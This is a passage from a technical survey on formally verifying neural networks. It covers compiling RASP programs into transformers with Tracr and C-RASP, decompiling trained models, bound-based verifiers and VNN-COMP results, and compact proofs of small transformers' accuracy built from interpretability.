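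Sorting was different, because one-layer models did as well as models with the two layers the program uses. They seem to have counted how often each token of the small alphabet occurs and worked out the sorted order from the counts, while the program compares tokens with each other. So a trained model can do the same task as a program without running the same algorithm.

### How Tracr writes the weights

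Weiss and colleagues worked out which architecture a program needs but not its weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler that does the rest. It has six steps:

1. Draw a graph of the program's operations.
2. List the values that each variable might take. This list is finite because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are fixed.
3. Turn each elementwise operation into a small ReLU network and each pair of `select` and `aggregate` into an attention head.
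4. Assign these parts to layers so that every operation comes after the ones it depends on.
5. Give each variable its own coordinates in the vector at each position.
6. Fill in the weight matrices.

Softmax never gives a position a weight of exactly zero, so Tracr approximates zero with a very small weight. In the letter-counting program, the score is 1 for a matching letter and 0 for any other. Tracr multiplies the scores by 100, which leaves a non-matching position with about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ times the weight of a matching one. For numerical functions such as 1/x − 1, the first layer of the feedforward network sorts its input into buckets around the values that can occur, and the second layer assigns each bucket an output.

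Tracr cannot compile every RASP program. RASP lets a programmer combine two tests with AND or OR. A head can implement AND by adding the two scores, since the sum is highest where both tests succeed. Adding the scores fails for OR because a position that passes both tests scores 2 and a position that passes only one scores 1, so after the multiplication by 100 the head ignores the position that scores 1. Lindner and colleagues prove that, apart from special cases, no other choice of attention weights solves this problem. Tracr therefore forbids such combinations, and the programmer has to merge the variables first.

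Tracr's models also use more dimensions than they need. A program that computes the fraction of x's so far becomes a model with 14 dimensions per position, 12 of which only encode the input. Lindner and colleagues compressed such models by training a projection to fewer dimensions while keeping all the other weights fixed. Six dimensions were enough for this program. The compressed model kept the variables that the program needs and dropped the letters that don't affect its output.

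The results for a sorting program were less reassuring. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its internal vectors had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original, where 1 would mean they point the same way. The original program uses one coordinate per possible position to store each token's target position, while the compressed model seems to use a single number. Training could adjust only the projection but still changed the computation, so a proof about the original program doesn't apply to the compressed model.

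### Exact compilation with C-RASP

In *Counting Like Transformers*, Yang and Chiang (2024) introduced C-RASP, the counting language discussed in earlier sections, partly because RASP and Tracr make unrealistic assumptions. They proved that every C-RASP program compiles exactly into a transformer with softmax attention, for inputs of any length.

The compilation is exact because C-RASP uses attention only to count. Counting requires only equal attention scores, and softmax gives equal scores exactly equal weights. With a start marker in front, the head at position i outputs the count so far divided by i + 1. Two counts at the same position can still be compared because they have the same divisor. After "(()", for example, the heads output 2/4 for opening brackets and 1/4 for closing ones.

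A program for balanced brackets counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position and marks every position where the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones. It then counts the marks, and accepts if there are none and the two totals are equal. This nests one count inside another, so the compiled transformer has two layers. The depth hierarchy for C-RASP relies on the same correspondence between nesting depth and number of layers. The compiler stores every value next to its negative, which makes the average of each vector zero. Layer normalisation, the rescaling step in standard transformers, therefore changes only the scale of the values.

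C-RASP achieves this exactness by allowing a narrower range of programs. Yang and Chiang suspect that it cannot express "the string contains two a's in a row", because counts give little information about which tokens are neighbours. The rule that every key must have a value right after it has the same problem. RASP can find a token's neighbour with one `select` that compares positions.

| Assumption about | RASP | Tracr | C-RASP |
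| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| attention | exact average over the marked positions | softmax that comes close to such an average | softmax with equal scores |
| tests on pairs of positions | any | those that a dot product can express | none |
| feedforward steps | can compute any function | approximate the function | exact |
| input length | any | fixed maximum | any |
| layer normalisation | ignored | left out | standard |

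C-RASP's guarantee assumes exact real numbers, so on real hardware it holds only up to some input length.

### When a proof carries over

The safety argument for compiled models combines two proofs, one that the program meets its specification on every input and one that the compiler preserves the program's behavior. Together they imply that the network meets the specification too. Software engineers already use this approach with CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it generates behaves like the source program.

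The program itself can be easy to verify. One way to sort a list of different numbers is to move each number to the position given by how many numbers on the list are smaller. For 30, 10, 20 these counts are 2, 0 and 1, so 10 goes to position 0, 20 to position 1 and 30 to position 2. This always works because if a is less than b, then a and every number smaller than a are smaller than b, which gives b a higher count. The n numbers therefore have n different counts between 0 and n − 1, and each position receives exactly one number, in ascending order. For lists of 100 different whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, this proof covers more than 10²⁹⁷ inputs.

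The proof also requires the numbers to be distinct. With 10, 10, 20 the counts are 0, 0 and 2, so two numbers are assigned to position 0 and none to position 1. A specification that allows repeated numbers needs a different program. The version by Lindner and colleagues breaks ties by adding a small multiple of each number's position to the number itself.

A computation can be hard to verify even when it is written as a program. Deciding whether a B-RASP program accepts any input is EXPSPACE-complete, and the same problem is undecidable for C-RASP. As with the sawtooth network, the sorting proof is short because the author already knew why the construction works.

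The compiler is harder to trust than the program. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) reports that Tracr rejects some valid RASP programs and compiles others incorrectly, including some that average over more than one position. Even a compiler without such bugs has to account for floating-point rounding. Rounding sometimes helps. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ to 1 gives exactly 1, so the stray weight on non-matching letters disappears. But letter counts of 299 and 300 produce averages of 1/300 and 1/301, which round to the same number in bfloat16, so no later step can recover the difference between the counts.

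Tracr's design should make such errors manageable. The compiler determines which values can occur, so if the total error at a step is smaller than the distance to the edge of a bucket, the lookup returns the right output and the error does not build up. A correctness proof would have to show that the error stays below this limit at every step, given the number format and order of additions that the hardware uses. Yang and Chiang prove a compiler correct, but only for exact arithmetic.

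The biggest obstacle is that the argument starts from a program, while language models come from training. Weiss and colleagues don't expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP, or in any other programming language. When a proven program does exist for a task, one could simply run it, so compiling it into a transformer seems worthwhile mainly if the result will be part of a larger network. Lindner and colleagues suggest something similar as a test of understanding, in which researchers replace a component of a trained model with a compiled one and see whether the model still works.

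### Getting programs out of trained models

One way around this obstacle is to restrict training so that the result is always a program. In 2023, Friedman, Wettig and Chen did this with Transformer Programs, which are modified transformers with discrete variables and discrete attention. Each head writes to its own part of the vector instead of adding its output to a shared one. After training, the weights convert directly into readable code. The models are designed for this conversion, so a proof about the code would apply to the discrete model. But these are not ordinary transformers, and because training produced the code, it has no author who can explain why it works.

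Thurnherr and Riesen generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them with Tracr, and trained a larger transformer to translate the weights back into code. On 1,000 new programs, this decompiler recovered 26 percent exactly, and 73 percent of its outputs computed the same function as the original program. Users don't have to trust the decompiler, because any output that compiles to the same weights is a correct description of the network.

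This check cannot be done on trained networks, because no compiler produced their weights. Thurnherr and Riesen note that Tracr's weights are sparse and orderly, while trained weights are dense and unstructured. Their decompiler also has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) recovered programs from ordinary small transformers. They wanted to test a conjecture from *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) that transformers generalise to inputs longer than those in training if a short program in a restricted version of RASP solves the task.

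The method first rewrites the whole transformer as a program in D-RASP, a new dialect that uses softmax. This translation would be exact if layer normalisation could be replaced with a fixed linear step without changing the model's behaviour. However, the program has a separate variable for every path that information can take through the layers, so its length grows exponentially with depth. On the task of finding the most frequent token in a string, a one-layer model became a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer model became one of 16,201,616 lines.

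The method then removes every line that has little effect on the output and tries to replace the remaining matrices with simple operations such as "equal to the previous token". Both of those programs shrank to the same three lines, which count each token and output the most frequent one.

The models had one to four layers, up to four heads per layer and vectors of 16 to 256 numbers. Huang and colleagues trained them on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Decompilation counted as a success if the short program gave the same answer as the model on at least 90 percent of random inputs. Among the best models for 11 algorithmic tasks, decompilation succeeded for the eight that generalised to longer inputs and failed for the other three (parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols). For 17 formal languages, it succeeded for nine of the 14 models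 that generalised and for none of the other three.

Success also depended on the random seed. Huang and colleagues trained ten models for each of the eight successful tasks, using the same settings but different seeds, and the table shows the results.

| Task | Models decompiled | Models that generalised | Different programs found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| most frequent token | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| majority of bits | 10 | 10 | 1 |
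| three interleaved majorities | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| copying, no repeated pairs of tokens | 7 | 10 | 4 |
| copying, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| copying backwards, no repeated tokens | 9 | 8 | 4 |

Someone verifying a model might not care whether it generalises beyond its maximum input length. Huang and colleagues studied six models that were nearly perfect at the training lengths but failed on longer inputs. When they required a match only at the training lengths, they could decompile three of the models but not the other three. A model can therefore be right almost all the time without containing a short program that this method can find.

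One recovered program shows how much is still missing for a proof. It comes from a one-layer model that reads brackets nested at most four deep and predicts which symbols may come next. The program averages over all tokens so far and then applies three rules. It allows an opening bracket if fewer than four brackets are open, a closing bracket if at least one is open, and the end of the string if none are. It is easy to prove that these rules produce only correctly nested strings, because the number of open brackets stays between zero and four and is zero at the end.

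This proof doesn't carry over to the model, which made at least one wrong prediction on 1.7 percent of strings of 101 to 150 symbols, whereas the rules are always right. The link between the rules and the recovered program is also informal, because the line that applies them is still a learned function, and Huang and colleagues inferred the rules from its behaviour on a few sample inputs. A 90 percent match is good evidence about how a model works but far too weak for verification, since the faulty addition checkers in the previous section were typically wrong on only one example in several million.

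The exact translation is too long to read, and the readable program only approximates the model. If a recovered program matched its model exactly, existing tools might be able to check it. Huang and colleagues prove that D-RASP programs are equivalent to C-RASP programs if they round their values, ignore positions and meet a condition on their weights. Jiang and colleagues have built an automatic verifier for C-RASP programs.

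Huang and colleagues have not applied their method to language models, and they think a whole language model is unlikely to be equivalent to a simple RASP program. Language models may still contain small programs for particular tasks. The program they recovered for copying text without repeated tokens finds the previous occurrence of the current token and outputs the token that followed it. Researchers have found attention heads in language models that do the same thing.

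### Compiled models as answer keys

Researchers originally built Tracr to test interpretability methods. When they use such a method to explain how a trained model does something, they usually have no independent way to check the explanation. With a compiled model, they can compare the explanation with the program it was compiled from.

Compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, and a method might succeed on them only for that reason. InterpBench, a collection of test models, addresses this with new transformers trained to carry out the same computations as compiled ones, in the same components but with more natural weights. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) tried to add 30 more programs this way in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* and kept only the 8 whose retrained models passed a check.

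Tan and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict which connections between a model's components belong to the circuit for a task. Their measure is roughly the chance that a connection inside the circuit gets a higher score than one outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. On 16 models that the network had not seen, the median was 0.946. A different method, fitted to each model separately, reached 0.950. They limit their conclusions to such semi-synthetic models because they know of no established way to get provably correct circuits for real models.

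Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, used compiled models to test whether one can tell that two networks run the same algorithm without knowing what the algorithm is. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count duplicates. They then made 100 variants of each program's transformer, with different architectures and weights. Their similarity score averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

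The variants were at least 96 percent accurate, which is enough for this kind of experiment, but a variant that gets even one list wrong no longer has the original program's guarantee. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for an interpretability method, since results on them may not generalise to models that nobody designed.

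## What automatic verifiers can prove, in theory and on benchmarks

Few trained networks come with a program that someone could verify instead, so an automatic verifier works from the weights and a specification. It computes bounds on the network's output and checks whether they rule out every violation of the specification. If the bounds are too loose, it divides the problem into smaller cases and tries again. The best verifiers settle most of the problems in the field's annual competition, including some about a network with 138 million parameters. But the competition's transformer benchmark uses tiny models, and most of the competition's specifications are simple.

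### Bounds, triangles and splits

Interval arithmetic gave such loose ranges for the sawtooth network because it bounds each unit separately. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives the example of x − x, which is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1 interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1.

A network with two ReLU units can compute the absolute value of x as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Suppose the specification requires an output of at most 1.5 for all x between −1 and 1. The highest output is 1, but interval arithmetic bounds each unit separately at 1 and adds the bounds to get 2, so the proof fails. Splitting the input range at 0 solves the problem. For x between −1 and 0, the first unit is 0 and the second is at most 1, so the output is at most 1. The other half works the same way.

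A linear relaxation gives tighter bounds because it keeps the connection between a unit's input and its output. For x between −1 and 1, the graph of y = max(0, x) runs flat from (−1, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (1, 1). It lies inside the triangle with those three corners, which three inequalities describe:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ (x + 1)/2

The verifier replaces the unit with this triangle. The triangle contains points that the unit can't produce, such as y = ½ at x = 0, but its sides are straight, so linear programming can find the highest possible output. If the unit's input ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the top side is y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l). In the absolute-value network, the top sides for the two units are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. These add up to 1, so the verifier can prove the specification without a split.

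The triangle relaxation is not always tight enough to prove a true bound. For example, the network y + max(0, x − y) computes the larger of two numbers. For inputs between 0 and 1, the relaxation allows the ReLU unit to output up to (x − y + 1)/2, so the network's output can be as high as (x + y + 1)/2. At x = y = 1 this bound is 1.5, but the true maximum is 1. Splitting on the unit's state gives the exact maximum, because the output is x when the unit is on and y when it is off.

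Branch and bound repeats this procedure. The verifier bounds the output over the whole region, and if the bound doesn't prove the region safe, it splits an input range or an unstable unit into two cases and bounds each separately. It drops a case once the bounds prove it safe, so a single bound can cover a huge number of on/off patterns at once. For ReLU networks the method is complete, because in the worst case it solves one linear program for every on/off pattern.

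Most engineering effort goes into making each bound tight and fast to compute. The verifier α,β-CROWN keeps only one lower and one upper line per unit. This is less precise than a triangle but runs quickly on graphics processors. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, so the tool can adjust the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound.

### Which functions have verifiable networks

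The expressivity theorems most useful for verification ask which functions have a network that a cheap method can analyse accurately.

Baader, Mirman and Vechev prove that for every continuous function on a bounded, closed region and every error δ > 0, there is a ReLU network on which interval arithmetic is almost exact. For any box of inputs in the region, the interval bounds computed for the network differ from the function's true minimum and maximum on that box by at most δ.

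The proof cuts the function into thin horizontal slices of height δ/2. It builds each slice from "bumps", small networks that output 1 on one box of a grid and fall to 0 just outside it. Another unit caps the sum of the bumps in each slice at 1. Interval arithmetic adds up the uncertainty from every bump, but the cap limits each slice's total to the slice's own height. For any box of inputs, at most four slices add any uncertainty, two at each end of the output range.

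So for any trained network, there is another with about the same accuracy, for which interval analysis can prove nearly as much as a complete verifier could prove about the original. Requiring networks to be verifiable therefore doesn't rule out any continuous function, at least if a small error is acceptable.

The theorem only guarantees that such a network exists. The grid has 10⁷⁸⁴ cells for a 784-pixel image with ten steps per pixel. Baader, Müller and colleagues report in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) that Wang and colleagues later found a more efficient construction and gave the first results on how hard such networks are to construct.

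The hardness proof for feedforward networks shows why no conversion can be fast for every network unless P = NP. The proof turns a 3-SAT formula into a network whose maximum output is 0 if the formula is satisfiable and at most −1 if it is not. If an algorithm could quickly convert any such network into one that interval analysis can bound to within ¼, a single interval calculation would solve 3-SAT.

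Mirman and colleagues proved that interval analysis cannot compute exact bounds on every box for any ReLU network for the absolute value. With a suitable network, though, the error can be as small as we like. The table shows which functions have at least one network that each method can bound exactly.

| Method | One input, never decreasing | One input, convex | One input, any straight pieces | Larger of two inputs |
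| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intervals | yes | no | no | no |
| Triangles | yes | yes | open in 2023 | no |
| Several units jointly | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The last column is surprising because the larger of two numbers is easy to bound by hand. It never decreases when an input grows, so its maximum over a box is at the top corner. Yet Baader and colleagues (2023) prove that triangle bounds are inexact for every finite ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers. Somewhere on the line x = y there is a small neighbourhood in which each unit either switches exactly on that line or doesn't switch at all. There, the whole network can be reduced to y + max(0, x − y) without loosening the triangle bounds, and that network has the gap between 1 and 1.5 calculated above.

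Relaxations that treat several units jointly avoid this obstacle but have their own limit. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give an example in which the first layer can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint, (1, 1). Any convex region that contains the first two points also contains the midpoint. The next layer computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is 0 at (1, 1) but at least 1 at every point the first layer can output. A verifier that handles one layer at a time with convex regions therefore can't prove a lower bound above 0, even if it treats all units in a layer jointly. The error can be made arbitrarily large, and treating any fixed number of layers jointly doesn't remove the problem.

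Mao and colleagues prove that the joint method can be made exact either by adding a polynomial number of well-chosen ReLU units, without changing the function the network computes, or by splitting the inputs into suitable convex parts. The result on splitting gives a theoretical argument for branch and bound.

### Training networks to be verifiable

Since the right weights make verification easy, researchers have tried to find them by training. In certified training, a verifier computes an upper bound on the highest loss that an allowed change to an input could cause, and training reduces that bound instead of the ordinary loss.

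The best methods use intervals for this, although intervals are the loosest of the common relaxations. The 2023 paper explains this by citing earlier work by Jovanović and colleagues, who found that tighter relaxations give training objectives that are much harder to optimise. But intervals also constrain the weights heavily, which reduces accuracy.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives recent figures for two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 with ten classes and TinyImageNet with 200. A change of 2/255 means that every colour value may move by up to two of its 255 steps. An image counts towards proven accuracy if α,β-CROWN proved within 1,000 seconds that the network labels it correctly under every allowed change.

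| Images and allowed change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Proven accuracy | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Networks trained without regard to verification had already passed 95 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2019, so training for verification sacrifices a lot of accuracy. Progress has also been slow. In 2019, Baader, Mirman and Vechev cited 32.0 percent as the best proven accuracy for changes of 8/255, with an ordinary accuracy of 49.5 percent.

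The wide network has higher ordinary accuracy than the narrower one but lower proven accuracy. It isn't necessarily less robust, because the verifier ran out of time on 14.3 percent of the images. The wide network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.3 to 74.6 percent, compared with 66.0 to 72.6 percent for the narrower one.

Tighter relaxations might reduce the loss of accuracy if someone could solve the optimisation problem. For functions of one input, the 2023 paper shows that they give exact bounds for many more networks. But with two or more inputs, even the triangle relaxation is severely limited, so it is unclear how much tighter relaxations would help.

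### Results from the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers on standard problems every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 edition had eight teams and 16 benchmarks in its main track. In 2026, 13 tools competed on 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions. Each tool ran on a single cloud machine with at most one mid-range graphics processor. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer, and received none for "don't know".

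| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share of questions solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% |

Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, which came second, in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code writing the program.

Nearly a third of the questions come from one benchmark of very small networks, which α,β-CROWN solved completely. It solved 91 percent of the remaining questions. Results on individual benchmarks vary much more.

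| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes | 100% |
| Two-level lattice networks | up to 67 million | 2 | 10 minutes | 100% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 80% |
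| Traffic signs, weights mostly ±1 | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 8 minutes | 80%, all counterexamples |
| Hard cases from certified training | not given | 3,072 or more | 6 minutes | 63% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 61.5% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The lattice networks have only two inputs, and Ferlez and Shoukry proved that networks of this form are easy to verify when the number of inputs is fixed. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG-16 cases, which range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all of them. The vision transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters than VGG-16, yet many questions about them remain open. No tool proved any case safe on the traffic-sign networks. Their weights are restricted to two values, which saves memory but evidently doesn't make verification easier.

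One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, but a wrong claim of safety would probably go unnoticed because the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all cases with known counterexamples. They warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

Errors of this kind matter because a proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. NeuralSAT had 94 answers marked wrong and α,β-CROWN had one. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network, but they have no such check for a claim of safety. They hope eventually to require a proof of each such claim that separate software can verify. Rounding is another difficulty because many verifiers assume exact real numbers, while on actual hardware a borderline counterexample can appear or disappear depending on the order of additions.

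### Why hardness doesn't prevent these successes

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and the competition shows that particular networks can be much easier to verify. One benchmark encodes 100 random 3-SAT formulas as ReLU networks with one hidden layer, much as the hardness proof does. Four tools solved all 100. The formulas have at most 100 variables, a size that modern search methods handle easily.

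Half of the formulas in the same benchmark are satisfiable, and each of these produces a network with a fault. Two tools, NNV and n2v, found the fault in all 50 faulty networks but couldn't prove any of the other 50 safe.

Networks used in practice have other features that make them easier to verify. Many specifications cover only a small region around one input, so most units never switch inside it. Some networks have only a few inputs, and others are trained to have tight bounds. Trained networks also contain a lot of redundancy. Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, merge units that have nearly the same output throughout the region and add the possible error to the next layer, so a proof for the smaller network also holds for the original.

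These advantages can disappear when a network is rewritten to have more unstable units, even if its outputs stay the same. On ReluSplitter, a benchmark of networks rewritten this way, the two leading tools still solved all 120 questions, but PyRAT solved only 78 percent.

The overall success rate is not a reliable estimate of the chance of verifying an arbitrary network. Participants voted on which benchmarks to include in the main track and could tune their tools to them, which could raise the rate. But some designers deliberately removed the easy cases, which would lower it.

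### Why language models remain out of reach

The first obstacle is that models are large and bounds on attention are loose. The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers and three attention heads, and their designers replaced the usual layer normalisation with a simpler operation. An attention score is a sum of products of uncertain numbers. If a head multiplies 64 pairs of numbers that can each be anywhere between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic bounds the sum between −64 and 64, or between −8 and 8 after the standard scaling. Softmax turns that range into attention weights anywhere from almost 0 to almost 1, so the bounds give practically no information about where the head attends. The next layer's bounds are then computed from these loose ones.

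*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gets further by describing the possible scores more precisely. It certifies statements about where heads attend in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model from 2019, for small changes around five sample inputs. The certificates don't cover what the model writes. CROWN-style linear bounds did better than intervals on small models but worse on GPT-2. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks usually give up completeness to scale.

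Text also differs from images in that it can't vary continuously, since there is nothing halfway between two words. A verifier can draw a box around the vectors that represent words, but most points in the box correspond to no text, and there are far too many real strings to check one by one. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) therefore concludes that verification is practical only if the allowed inputs have a compact symbolic description, such as a finite automaton. It also argues against just limiting how fast a model's output can change, because such limits become very pessimistic over many layers and prevent the sharply focused attention that a model needs to carry out an algorithm.

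The safeNLP benchmark, the competition's closest approach to language, shows how much these workarounds leave out. It covers two small classifiers, one that recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot and one for medical questions. A separate language model, which is not part of the verified network, first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The classifier, which has 128 hidden units, takes only those numbers as input. The specification requires the classifier to give the same answer everywhere in the smallest box around the vectors for a sentence and several rewordings of it. Both leading tools settled all 1,080 questions within 20 seconds each, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But a counterexample may be a point that no sentence produces, and a proof does not cover rewordings whose vectors fall outside the box.

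A general chatbot has no complete formal specification to verify. Competition specifications are mostly inequalities between numbers, such as "the score for this label stays the highest". Bollig's point about pictures of dogs applies even more strongly to requirements such as "never help anyone build a weapon". Nobody has written down exactly which texts would violate that requirement, and the answer can depend on who is asking and what they already know. A faster verifier would not help, because it would still need a precisely stated property to check.

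## Proofs built from explanations of trained transformers

The verifiers in the competition work from a network's weights, without an explanation of how the network does its task. Researchers who have such an explanation can use it to write a shorter proof. They have done this for models with a few thousand parameters, on tasks with exact right answers. Most of these proofs guarantee that a model is right on some percentage of its inputs, which is weaker than guaranteeing that it meets a specification on all of them.

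### The largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has one layer with one attention head, no feedforward step and 8,320 parameters. The 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, are few enough to test a model on all of them. On average, the models are right on 99.92 percent of inputs.

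All the models work in much the same way. The attention score of a number rises by about 1.24 for each step up in size and depends on little else. After softmax, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it would. For the input 5, 10, 39, 40, the head gives about 77 percent of its attention to 40 and 23 percent to 39. It then raises the output score of each number in proportion to the attention that number received, so the model outputs 40. This copying step is less reliable for numbers up to about 6, but only 2,401 inputs contain no larger number.

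Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem that a certain calculation, run on the weights of any model of this shape, never returns more than the model's true accuracy. The second is the record of running that calculation on one model, which proves a lower bound on that model's accuracy. The bound holds even if the explanation of how the model works is wrong, though it will then be low. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation, and compare 102 proof strategies.

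A brute-force proof runs the model on every input. A much shorter proof uses the fact that the model has only one attention layer. For example, on the input 7, 20, 40, 12, the proof must show that the wrong answer 33 scores lower than the correct answer 40. Each number in the input raises or lowers the score of 33 relative to that of 40, and apart from a positive factor these effects add up. If 20 raises the relative score of 33 more than 7 does, replacing 7 with a second 20 can only help 33, so if 33 loses on 20, 20, 40, 12, it also loses on the original input. For other wrong answers, 7 may raise the relative score more, so the proof also checks 7, 7, 40, 12. The proof therefore only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are roughly 64³ such combinations. The order of the numbers has a small effect, and the proof allows for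 the worst order.

Going below 64³ means considering only two of the three numbers at a time, which loses information. Suppose one part of the calculation contributes y and another contributes −y, where y is between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0, but minimising each part separately gives 0 − 10 = −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the average of one part into the other before they minimise. In this example, that gives the exact answer.

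| Proof | What it goes through | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| brute force | all inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| cubic | combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| sub-cubic | combinations of two numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| sub-cubic, without moving averages | combinations of two numbers | 2 million | 34.9% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof by another factor of 16 lowers it by another 25 points, and the strategies with the most shortcuts guarantee only about 30 percent. The cubic proof's advantage over brute force would be larger for longer inputs, because each extra number multiplies the length of the brute-force proof by more than 64, while the length of the cubic proof grows only with the square of the input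 length.

A guarantee of 95.3 percent still leaves nearly 800,000 inputs without a proof, although the average model gets only about 13,000 wrong. If only the average accuracy is needed, random testing can estimate it with less computation, but with a small chance of a misleading result.

### Errors that might line up

Gross and colleagues could not shorten the proofs much further without losing most of the guarantee. The model's attention scores form a 64 × 64 table, with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the head might attend to. One pattern, in which all rows are the same and the scores rise from left to right, accounts for almost the whole table. Its strength (the largest singular value) is about 7,800, while the next pattern's is about 13.

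But the model stores this table as the product of four smaller matrices. A proof that avoids multiplying them has to replace each matrix with its main pattern and bound the remainder. Each remainder is small, but the proof must allow for the worst way the remainders could combine. The resulting bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guaranteed accuracy drops to almost zero.

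For example, the sum of 10,000 errors, each +1 or −1, is usually around 100 in magnitude if the signs are random, but it can reach 10,000 in the worst case. A proof that assumes the worst case at three successive steps can end up with a limit a million times too large. The proof can't rely on the signs merely looking random, and working them out exactly requires the long calculation it was meant to avoid.

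Gross and colleagues call these errors "structureless". They speculate that in many networks there is no short, human-readable explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. One remedy they suggest is a heuristic guarantee about the typical case, which, unlike a proof, would not rule out a rare failure.

### Testing an explanation by the proof it gives

In the AXRP podcast episode *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross describes interpretability as compressing explanations of large models, and proofs as a way to measure how much they are compressed. A proof tests the explanation as well as the model. In the 2024 experiments, among proofs of the same type, the guarantee was tighter for models whose attention table was closer to the single pattern.

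In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied this test to networks for which earlier researchers had published two different explanations. The networks have one hidden layer and no attention, and they combine two shuffles of five objects into one. This is much easier than combining a long list of shuffles, since there are only 120 × 120 = 14,400 inputs.

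The new explanation uses five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. Every shuffle of five objects corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves these points onto one another. Many of the trained networks contain hidden units for all pairs of these points, with weights that encode how the points look from one direction. If a network did this exactly, its score for a proposed answer would depend only on how that answer differs from the right one. All 14,400 inputs would then be equivalent, and a single run would show whether the network gets them all right.

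The verifier constructs this exact version of the network and runs it once to find the margin by which the right answer outscores the others. For each input, it then calculates how far the real network's scores could be from the exact version's. If this distance is smaller than the margin, the real network is right on that input. The procedure took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying all inputs, and the advantage grows with the number of possible shuffles.

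Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks, which averaged 100 percent accuracy when tested on all inputs. The proof guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of them, but its lower bound was 0 for about half. Many of the failures had a visible cause, such as missing hidden units for some pairs of points. Networks trained the same way can therefore be equally accurate even though only some fit a known explanation well enough for a short proof.

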